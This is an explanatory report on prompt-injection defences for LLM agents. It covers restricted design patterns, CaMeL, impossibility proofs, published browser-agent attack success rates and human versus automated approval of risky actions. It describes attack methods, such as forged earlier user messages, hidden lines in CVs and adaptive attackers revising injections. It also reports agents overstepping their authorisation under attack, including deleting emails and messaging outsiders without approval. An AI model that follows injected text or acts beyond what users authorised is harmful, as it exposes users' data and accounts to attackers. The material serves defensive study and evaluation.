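A refund limit caps the loss after someone has deceived the agent. Developers can also design a system so that outside text can't trigger certain actions. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six design patterns for agents with more limited abilities.

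| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the details of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
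| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools. Another, without tools, reads outside text and stores its answers in variables that the first can't open | Change what is in the variables |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before outside text arrives, and ordinary software runs it | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Act through any text that remains |

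The guarantees cover only some of the harm an injection can do. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the boss. With a fixed plan, a malicious calendar entry can't make the assistant write to anyone else or delete anything, but it can alter the schedule the boss receives. Similarly, if the recruiter uses map-reduce, so that a separate model reads each CV and returns only a score, the hidden line can't affect other candidates' scores or reach the recruiter's email. But it can still achieve its purpose of raising the score of the candidate who wrote it.

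How much usefulness is lost by restricting an assistant depends on its job. One that helps people find files on their computers would be immune to anything written in the files if it could only use a fixed set of commands, but it would lose most of the benefit of a model that understands loosely worded searches. An agent that answers questions from a database can run code on the data without letting the model read it, but then the model can't judge whether the results answer the question. For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss, because incoming emails should very seldom determine which actions the assistant takes. That assumption is questionable for office work, where people often act on requests they receive by email.

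CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on the dual-LLM pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. Willison explains the flaw that CaMeL's developers found in the pattern. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes, the model without tools has to read the notes to find the address. An injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planning model then sends the document to the wrong person, even though the injection never reached it.

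CaMeL deals with this by keeping track of where each piece of data came from. When a user asks it to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder, it works as follows:

1. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The model without tools reads the email and returns an address.
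4. The software records that the address came from the email, and so from an untrusted source.
5. Before sending anything, the software applies a rule that recipients must be trusted. If the address isn't on the user's trusted list, it can ask the user to approve the message.

The email therefore can't add a step to the program, and data can't go anywhere the rules forbid, however the attacker words the email. The email's contents may still be false, and the protection depends on the quality of the rules. CaMeL's developers say they haven't fully solved prompt injection, because someone has to write and maintain the rules, and users may tire of approving messages.

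Enforcing the rules can also make an agent less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's rules halved its usefulness on a set of simulated banking tasks. Garby's rival design also labels every piece of data, and computer-checked proofs cover how the labels spread. With enforcement always on, an agent built this way was about as useful as CaMeL without its rules, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Garby has an interest in making CaMeL's rules look like they sacrifice a lot of usefulness, and banking tasks may suit one design better than the other. But if the result holds elsewhere, much of CaMeL's loss of usefulness comes from how it enforces its rules, and engineers could reduce that loss.

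Some attacks don't give the agent instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) fed agents false data that the agents then acted on. They got web agents, including Claude in Chrome, to click where the attacker chose, and coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, to run the attacker's code. A defence that only separates instructions from data could miss such an attack, because the attacker's text is data. Choi and colleagues attribute the attacks' success to the agents' failure to isolate trusted data from untrusted data. CaMeL's labels address that failure.

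These designs help application developers, as Willison points out, but ordinary users gain little from them for now.

### Whether full prevention is impossible

David C and OpenAI say prompt injection may never be solved, though neither offers a proof. Three papers from 2026 contain proofs, but the proofs cover less than the papers' titles suggest.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. They prove that a wrapper can't have all three of these properties at once:

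- It gives similar prompts similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every output safe.

Suppose prompts are arranged along a line, with a danger score that rises smoothly, and a prompt counts as safe if it scores below 10. The wrapper leaves the safe prompts at 9.9, 9.99 and 9.999 unchanged. Since similar prompts must get similar rewrites, it must also pass the prompt at exactly 10 to the model unchanged, even though that prompt doesn't count as safe.

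The researchers checked the proof with software that verifies each step, so any doubt is about how well the assumptions match real systems. A prompt exactly on the threshold may do no harm, and showing that clearly dangerous prompts also get through requires further assumptions. More importantly, the theorem doesn't apply to filters that block prompts outright, because they treat two nearly identical prompts on either side of the threshold completely differently. It therefore doesn't cover signature filters or most of the classifiers described earlier. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude better training, checks on the model's output and human review.

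A second proof concerns the inside of the model. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a language model converts a word into the same numbers whether the word comes from the developer or an attacker. They then ask how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal numbers. If both kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

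½ × (1 − D)

where D measures how far the numbers for trusted text differ from those for untrusted text. D is 0 if the two sets of numbers have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. If D is 0.98, for example, even the best possible detector is wrong 1% of the time. Only when D is exactly 1 can it always be right.

Developers' and attackers' text obviously overlaps at the level of single words, since both use words like "the". Deeper inside the model, where the numbers also reflect context, Pant and colleagues plausibly assume that the two kinds of text overlap, but they don't prove it. They also argue that training on a finite number of examples can't guarantee that a model will resist every possible disguise of an attack. A model without that guarantee might still resist nearly all attacks in practice. The theorem doesn't cover systems in which outside software decides whether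 the model may use a tool, so it gives some theoretical support to the NCSC's preference for such controls.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes a problem that outside software doesn't automatically remove. Suppose an email asks an assistant to arrange a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should go ahead if the approval is real and refuse if the sender made it up. The email may contain no hidden command, and its wording may be identical in both cases.

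Their proof compares two situations in which the agent has the same information, one where the action is right and one where an attacker has faked the circumstances. The agent can't tell them apart, so it must act with the same probability, p, in both. It carries out the attack with probability p and refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. The two error rates therefore always add up to 1:

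p + (1 − p) = 1

When attacks perfectly imitate legitimate requests, an agent that acts 30% of the time falls for 30% of the attacks and refuses 70% of the legitimate requests. Training can't change the sum of these two error rates, which is always 100%. The same reasoning limits a filter's recall on perfect imitations of routine notes.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't shown that such a pair of situations exists in every system. If the assistant can ask the head of department, or look up the approval in a record that outsiders can't alter, the two situations no longer look the same and the theorem doesn't apply. They argue informally that attackers can always invent another claim that the available checks don't cover. A developer can counter this by limiting the agent to actions whose conditions it can check, but the agent will then refuse some legitimate requests.

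The proof is not specific to language models, so a human clerk who received the same email and couldn't check the approval would risk the same two errors. This makes OpenAI's comparison with fraud more apt for attacks of this kind than The Decoder suggests.

The paper's experiments show how badly current agents handle claims they can't check. In each of 150 scenarios, a user asked an email assistant for something that didn't involve sending email, and an attacking model wrote emails meant to make it send one anyway. The attacker had three series of up to 15 attempts per scenario, with feedback after each. The assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent an email in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrefined attack emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user that seemed to give permission. Without further changes, the best attack emails also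 worked in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

The test was hard because the assistant was instructed to act on its own, without asking the user whether to send, and had no way to check the forged messages. A real mail system normally keeps copies of what the user has sent, so software could expose the forgery by comparing the quoted message with those copies. That check wouldn't help with a false claim about an in-person conversation.

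Training a model against ordinary injections didn't help it resist claims of authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply or only invited a reply. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier distinguished them little better than chance. When the user had asked only for a summary, an undefended Llama model wrongly replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, while a version trained to resist injections replied to 88.2%. The cause of the increase is uncertain, since the trained version also replied more often to the emails that only invited a reply.

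Clearer limits did help in another test, where a colleague's email combined a task the assistant was allowed to do with a request to contact an outsider, which the user hadn't authorised. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models. A model could still ignore that instruction, but a rule in the mail software that held back every message to an outside address would have stopped the remaining 12% too.

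## Browser agents and their published attack success rates

A mail program can hold back every message to an outside address, but a browser agent is harder to confine because it has to use websites its developer has never seen. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, lets Claude read pages, click, type and fill in forms through accounts the user is already logged in to. Any page, advertisement or email Claude reads could contain a payload.

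Anthropic has published attack success rates for this product since August 2025. It chose the attacks, ran the tests and judged the results itself. The figures are still useful, partly because some of them show the product doing badly.

### From 23.6% to about 1%

Anthropic first piloted the extension with 1,000 paying customers. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted as a security measure, and Claude deleted them without checking with the user.

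The safeguards at that stage were fairly simple. Anthropic rewrote Claude's standing instructions, blocked some categories of website, such as financial services, and began testing classifiers. Claude normally asked the user before high-risk actions such as purchases, but Anthropic ran its tests in an autonomous mode that asks much less often. The new safeguards still let through 11.2% of attacks on the main test, but they cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, including instructions in form fields that people can't see.

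In November 2025 Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% for its new model, Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards. The fall from 11.2% to 1.4% doesn't measure progress directly, because the test had changed too. An automated attacker now combined techniques known to work and made 100 attempts in each simulated environment. But Anthropic also ran this test on an older model, Sonnet 4, and with the safeguards from the pilot, so the effects can be separated:

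| Model | No safeguards | Pilot safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

On these attacks, the better safeguards helped more than the better model did. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1% still represented "meaningful risk". The rate is the share of attempts reaching the model that succeeded. Anthropic didn't publish the share of environments in which the attacker eventually succeeded, which would have been higher if successes were spread across many environments.

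### Training and probes

Anthropic's first safeguard is training the model itself. It uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for recognising injections in simulated web pages and refusing to comply with them. The injections come from a library of attacks that Anthropic collects from its automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and detectors. This should work well against attacks that resemble earlier ones, but less well against new kinds of attack.

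The second safeguard uses detectors to scan the results of Claude's tool calls, such as the contents of a web page or email, before Claude acts on them. Anthropic now calls these detectors probes, but it doesn't say whether they read the text or, like the probes described earlier, the model's activations. If a probe finds a likely attack, the system warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. Claude can therefore still use a page that was wrongly flagged, but it can also ignore a correct warning.

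By 2026 Anthropic had added a classifier that checks Claude's actions before they run, which the next section examines.

### A stronger set of attacks

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that the extension, open to customers on every paid plan since the previous December, was generally available. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that the old test had stopped being useful, because no attack in it succeeded against the newest models even without probes or classifiers. Anthropic replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to find its weaknesses. The new test also changed how the model ran and how Anthropic judged success:

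| | November 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Automated attacker using known techniques | Attacks from professional red-teamers |
| Judging | A grading model that is no longer available | A more capable grading system, with people reviewing the successes |
| Extended thinking (reasoning before acting) | Off | On |
| Opus 4.5, no safeguards | 8.0% | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 safeguards | 1.4% | 16.7% |

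The success rate against Opus 4.5 with its 2025 safeguards was therefore about twelve times as high on the new test, although neither the model nor its probes had got worse. The new grading probably didn't cause the increase, since Anthropic says it produces fewer false positives, which would lower the rate.

Extended thinking may have contributed to the rise in the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, from 8.0% to 17.6%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, includes a browser test in which attacks on the earlier Opus 4.8 succeeded 17.8% of the time without extended thinking and 31.5% with it. A similar effect on Opus 4.5 could explain much of the rise. Extended thinking is less likely to explain why the probes stopped helping. They prevented more than four fifths of the successes in the first test but only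 about one in twenty in the second, most likely because they didn't detect the new attacks.

Something similar had already happened to the pilot safeguards. They halved the attack success rate in the test published with them, but three months later they reduced it by only 5% to 22%, depending on the model, against the automated attacker. This fits the warning in the retest of published defences about tests built from attacks the developer already knows.

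An attack success rate therefore depends on both the system and the attacks used against it, so Opus 4.5 with its 2025 probes has no single rate. A buyer who knew only the 1.4% figure would have badly underestimated what skilled attackers could do.

### What the zero covers

Opus 5 did much better on the stronger test. Attacks that reached it succeeded 3.8% of the time without safeguards, and never with the updated probes and the action classifier. With the same protection, the rate was also zero for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, and 0.3% for Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and considers them all low-severity.

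The system card, published in July 2026, gives more detail on what seems to be the same test or a similar one. The test used 129 simulated environments that Anthropic had kept out of training, with 10 attempts in each. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70% of attempts without safeguards and in none with them. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards, but in only 0.08%, or about one attempt in 1,290, with the same safeguards. So the safeguards account for most of the protection, and Opus 5's greater resistance also contributed to its good result.

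The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the zero holds only when Anthropic's strongest safeguards are on. The headline is still premature. If an attack would work in 2.3% of all environments like these, a random sample of 129 would miss every one of them about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.023)^129 ≈ 0.05

So the test can't rule out a weakness in up to about one environment in forty, even against attacks of the same kind. The attacks may also soon be out of date, as those of November 2025 were.

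Anthropic calls its browser test adaptive, but doesn't say whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks against the probes and classifier together. It argues that the two fail independently, because one checks what comes into the model and the other checks what goes out. That may well be true for the red-teamers' attacks, but the layers in Copilot also did different jobs, and Aim's researchers designed one email to get past all of them. When the card came out, Anthropic was still setting up a bug bounty that would pay outsiders to attack Opus 5 directly. Their attempts will reveal more about the combined safeguards than another fixed set of attacks could.

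### Models that change places

The Opus 5 card also reports results on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, in coding, computer use and other tool use, in which an attacker tries to cause irreversible harm such as deleting data or sending money. The test is static: the testers replayed 1,130 attacks from a public competition, selected because they had worked on several models. Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while other developers' models ran through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards.

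The chance that at least one attack succeeded against Opus 5 was 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant, at 16.5% after 15 attempts, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% and its predecessor GPT-5.5 at 20.8%.

These numbers make it tempting to rank the models, but the order among Anthropic's own models changes from one test to another:

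| Model, without safeguards | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | Browser test, per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 is the weakest of the three on the Gray Swan benchmark and the strongest in the browser. Mythos 5 does nearly as well as Opus 5 on Gray Swan but far worse in the browser. The same model can look safe in one setting and unsafe in another. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment. When it operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 57.1% of the time even with safeguards in place.

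Customers comparing browser agents have little other data. OpenAI published no attack success rate before or after the security update to its Atlas browser. Gray Swan's benchmark gives some information about OpenAI's models, but none about Atlas with its own safeguards.

### BrowseSafe++, a test with attacks from real websites

In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues at Perplexity, an AI search company, and two American universities published *BrowseSafe++*, a test that starts with injections found on real websites. They collected web pages that a deployed browser agent had read over the previous year. They kept 32,187 injections, left their wording unchanged and rewrote the surrounding pages to protect people's privacy. They then added 6,488 injections from an earlier benchmark.

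The collection probably leaves out the best-disguised attacks. A page was included only if it triggered the agent's classifier or matched a pattern, and then received at least four of six votes from three language models asked whether it contained an injection. About 96% of the injections in the full collection are explicit commands. The collection is therefore a sample of the attacks that current detectors can recognise. These may be most of the attacks on the web, but defenders worry more about the ones detectors miss.

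For the attack test, the researchers chose 1,024 tasks and seven models. They gave each model a user's request, a page containing an injection, and a sandbox with files, mail and invented private data. Before each run, they defined what would count as success for the attacker. If the original injection failed, the software proceeded as follows:

1. It recorded which parts of the attacker's goal the agent had not carried out.
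2. A language model examined the run and suggested why the attack had failed.
3. Another model rewrote the injection, and could change its wording, format or place on the page.
4. The software restored the sandbox to its original state and tried again, up to 64 attempts in total.

When replayed unchanged, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. With up to 64 attempts, the attacker succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five models. GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the replay, so anyone choosing a model on that result would have passed over Sonnet 5, which resisted revised attacks much better.

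Many of these successful attacks changed only the agent's answer, for example by making it give the user false information. Attacks of this kind succeeded 40.57% of the time against Sonnet 5, while attacks that had to change something in the sandbox, such as a file or a message, succeeded 7.90% of the time. Against GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43% and 28.52%. The other models did poorly against both kinds.

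The choice of what to count also affects the results. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues had a language model judge whether an agent had moved towards the injected instruction, even without completing the attacker's goal. On 19.74% of pages, Sonnet 5 both followed the injection by this standard and recognised the page as an attack when asked only to classify it. In the replay, where the attacker's whole goal had to be met, attacks succeeded against it on 2.05% of tasks. Chen and colleagues also gave the agents different instructions, telling them in the separate test not to pause for confirmation.

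Across fifteen models, about three quarters of the injections that a model followed were ones it had identified correctly in the classification test. A model can evidently recognize an injection when asked to classify it and still follow it during a task. This supports using a separate detector that warns the model, as Anthropic's probes do.

### Comparing BrowseSafe++ with Anthropic's zero

Sonnet 5's 30.66% and the zero that Anthropic reports for the same model come from different setups. Anthropic's zero is for a product with probes and an action classifier. Chen and colleagues ran the models in their own sandbox under their own instructions and mention no product safeguards, so they almost certainly tested the models alone.

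Anthropic's figures without safeguards are therefore the right ones to compare. In its browser test, at least one of 10 attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 9 of 129 environments, or 7.0%. That is close to the 7.90% in *BrowseSafe++* for attacks that had to change something. The closeness is partly chance, because the attacks were different and the attacker in *BrowseSafe++* had up to 64 attempts. The two results don't contradict each other, but neither shows how often an attacker with 64 attempts and detailed feedback would succeed against the product with its safeguards on.

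The closest evidence comes from a detector that Chen and colleagues built themselves, a small text classifier that blocks a page before the agent reads it. They tested it with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the more vulnerable models:

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Up to 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Up to 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
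| User tasks completed without an attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, but the attacker succeeded on most tasks after a few revisions. Anthropic's safeguards might do considerably better, since they protect a more resistant model and also check its actions. But an action check has little to examine when an attack only changes what the agent tells the user, and most of the successful attacks against Sonnet 5 were of this kind.

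An attacker with 64 attempts and a report on each failure has a large advantage. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly what system they face, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. Both points are weaker if attackers first practise on their own accounts, as the email contest's winner said a real attacker would.

### Testing the formula for repeated attempts

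*BrowseSafe++* makes it possible to check the formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts. If the replay rate is p and the attacker makes 64 attempts, the predictions are:

| Model | Replay rate | Predicted after 64 attempts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
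| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

For Sonnet 5, the prediction is more than twice the observed rate. The formula assumes every task is equally vulnerable, but many tasks resisted every attempt. Suppose 69% of tasks could never be breached and each attempt on the rest had a 6.7% chance of success. The average success rate for a first attempt would still be about 2%, but after 64 attempts the attacker would have succeeded on about 31% of tasks, and further attempts would add almost nothing. These numbers were chosen to match the observed results, so they illustrate how resistant tasks can hold the total down but are not estimates of the real odds.

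For GPT-5.5 the error goes the other way, because the attacker learned from its failures. To reach 65% with a constant chance of success, it would have needed about 1.6% per attempt, more than three times the replay rate. The replay used text that someone else had written for another purpose. After that, the attacker wrote specifically for GPT-5.5.

For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the formula matches the observed rate at 64 attempts only because it underestimates the attacker's early progress and overestimates the later progress, and the two errors happen to cancel. After eight attempts, the formula predicts 28%, but the observed rate was already 79%, which would take a constant chance of nearly 18% per attempt. Over the remaining 56 attempts, the attacker's progress on the tasks it had not yet beaten corresponds to only about 2% per attempt. The attacker quickly learned to beat the easy tasks,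 then slowed down on the hard ones.

When attackers can't learn, the formula should err only by predicting too high a success rate. Gray Swan's fixed attacks allow a check. For Opus 5, the 0.2% rate after one attempt gives a prediction of 3.0% after 15, compared with the reported 2.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 3.1% rate after one attempt gives a prediction of 38%, compared with the reported 20.0%. Rounding could account for some of the gap for Opus 5, but not for the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates for Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% after one attempt and 63% after 100, where the formula predicts 99%.

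In an extreme example from the Opus 5 card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All 15 successes were in one scenario, so the average conceals a task where the attack worked about once in 13 attempts. If the success rate had been the same in every scenario, the attacker would have had a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in any given scenario and would have been expected to beat about nine of them.

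In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li show the effect of learning more directly, because they kept the scenarios and models the same and varied only how long the attacker could continue. A language model attacked other models in 21 scenarios and read their earlier responses before each new attempt. It succeeded 0–1% of the time on its first turn and 8.3–19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. The formula predicts a success rate of zero over any number of rounds if the first-turn rate is zero.

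Jain and colleagues also found large differences between scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario the attacker succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. An attacker who finds such a weakness can concentrate on it and succeed far more often than the average rate suggests.

A company therefore can't calculate its risk over many attempts from a developer's rate for one. It needs rates measured at several numbers of attempts, against attackers who can revise their text, and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The Opus 5 card reports much of this for Anthropic's models, which makes it far more useful to a customer than the single percentages in the 2025 announcements.

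## Human approval of high-risk actions, and its partial replacement by automatic review

Anthropic's recent browser results depend partly on a classifier that checks Claude's actions before they run. When the company first released Claude in Chrome, users made this check themselves by approving actions such as publishing or buying something before Claude carried them out. Security organisations still widely recommend this kind of human approval.

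OWASP treats a missing approval step as a form of "excessive agency", meaning that a model has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than is safe. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of an extension (a tool the model can use) that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. Excessive agency was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list of LLM risks. It is third in the 2026 edition, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Prompt injection stayed first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few incidents are on record.

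OWASP also advises putting the approval step in the software that carries out the action. In an application that writes and publishes social media posts, for example, the extension that publishes them should ask the user for approval. The systems that receive the model's requests should check whether each one is allowed, because a model left to decide when to ask may not ask. If the extension handles approval, the user is consulted before every post goes out, whatever the model has read.

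Human approval is meant for the abilities an agent still has after its developer has removed the unnecessary ones. OWASP calls the principle of removing them "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving agents only the minimum autonomy. Google's guidance for app developers, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, recommends strictly limiting a model's tools and requiring human approval for all high-impact operations.

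An action is high-risk if it has at least one of these features:

- Nobody can undo it, as with permanently deleting a file.
- It sends data out of the organisation.
- It spends money.
- It changes permissions, for example by giving another person access to a folder.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists sending external emails, changing access permissions, sharing data and running scripts as actions that need approval. Running scripts belongs on the list because a script can do any of the other three.

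The type of action doesn't always show whether it is high-risk. Anthropic notes that uploading code can be routine or a leak, depending on whether the destination is the team's private repository or a public one. Some actions, such as the image request in EchoLeak, also send data out without appearing to.

### Reviewing suspicious text and reviewing actions

A system can ask for approval when it reads something suspicious or when it is about to do something risky. Suppose an email assistant reads 10,000 emails in a month, and 10 of them contain attacks. A detector with 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate screens the emails, and a person reviews whatever it flags. The reviewer sees 6 of the attacks and about 100 harmless emails, but never sees the other 4 attacks.

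Now suppose that the company drops the detector and has the person approve every message the assistant wants to send outside the company. The user's own requests lead to 40 such messages in the month. Seven of the attacks try to make the assistant send data out, while the other three only try to change what it says in a summary. If all of them work on the model, the comparison looks like this:

| | Review of suspicious text | Review of outgoing messages |
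|---|---|---|
| Items the person sees | 106 | 47 |
| Attacks among them | 6 | 7 |
| Attacks the person never sees | 4 | 3 |

The wording of the seven attacks doesn't affect the second column. An attacker who finds phrasing that the detector doesn't recognise can reduce the first column's 6 to zero, but the attack still works only if the assistant tries to send the message, and that attempt goes to review. The reviewer also spends no time on attacks that fail to persuade the model. If only two of the seven succeed in persuading it, the reviewer sees 42 messages, and the other five attacks do no harm.

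These numbers apply to an assistant that rarely writes to outsiders. An assistant that sends 2,000 outside messages a month for a sales team would produce 2,007 approval requests, with the same 7 attacks among them, and the reviewer would soon stop reading the requests closely. Coding agents have this problem badly because many of the commands they run all day could do damage.

Reviewing actions misses attacks that only distort an answer, like many of those in *BrowseSafe++*. The hidden line in the CV sent to the recruiter is one if it only raises the applicant's score. The recruiter could require approval for interview invitations, but would then have to read the CV and not just the score.

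With either trigger, showing an attack to a person doesn't stop it. The share of attacks that human review stops is

share stopped = share shown to the reviewer × share of those that the reviewer refuses

In the second column of the table, a reviewer who refuses every attack they see would stop 70% of all attacks, and one who refuses half of those they see would stop 35%.

### What the reviewer needs to see

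A prompt that asks only whether the assistant may send an email gives the user almost nothing to judge. In another invented case, a user has asked for a summary of the morning's mail and the assistant now wants to send a message. A useful prompt would contain four details:

| Detail | In this case | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Send an email with an attachment | Whether the task needs it |
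| Recipient | An outside address the user has never written to | Whether the user knows this person |
| Data leaving | The salary spreadsheet | Whether this person should have it |
| Source of the request | An email that arrived this morning | Whether the user asked for it |

The first three details might not be enough for a busy person to spot the attack, since companies do send salary data to outside accountants. The source makes the attack clear, because the user asked for a summary and the instruction to send the spreadsheet came from somebody else's email.

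The source is also the hardest detail to supply, because most agents don't record which text led to an action. CaMeL's labels could provide at least part of it automatically.

An approval should also cover only what the person saw. Identra's *What is excessive agency?*, a security vendor's glossary entry, recommends tying approval to the exact operation and target. If the assistant changes the recipient after the user approves a message, the software should ask again. Claude in Chrome lets users choose between allowing a single action and always allowing actions on a site. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* calls allowing a single action the safest option and warns that always allowing actions may lead to unintended ones across the site.

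Even with all these details, attackers can sometimes deceive the person approving the action. Auth0 notes that OWASP's separate list for agents includes the manipulation of users into unsafe actions.

### How well people review

Approval fatigue and automation bias make people worse reviewers. Approval fatigue sets in when someone answers so many requests that they stop reading them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes because the system is usually right.

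Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on both, though it can't fully separate them. The figures come from Claude Code, its coding agent, which used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

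People can approve nearly every command and still be paying attention. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands. They may, but people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, and a routine command gives them much less to disagree with.

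A controlled experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automatic reviewer.

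The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows from those numbers:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
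| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, 110 would still have got through, compared with 116 for auto mode alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of 6. The commands that auto mode misses may just look less alarming.

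The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could easily cause this drop, although testers who click quickly without reading could also lower the later rate because they reach 50 prompts sooner. But fatigue can't be the main problem if testers approved about five in six dangerous commands near the start. They may have trusted Claude, not understood the command, or cared little about what happened to someone else's test environment.

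That last possibility is the main reason not to apply the 13.6% to developers in general. A developer whose own database is at stake has more reason to read the prompt and knows better what the command would do. The experiment also doesn't show how many safe commands the testers refused. Anthropic paid for the study and used it to justify a change that its customers wanted, so an independent replication would be valuable. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that real developers could do several times better than the testers and still do much worse than auto mode on commands like these.

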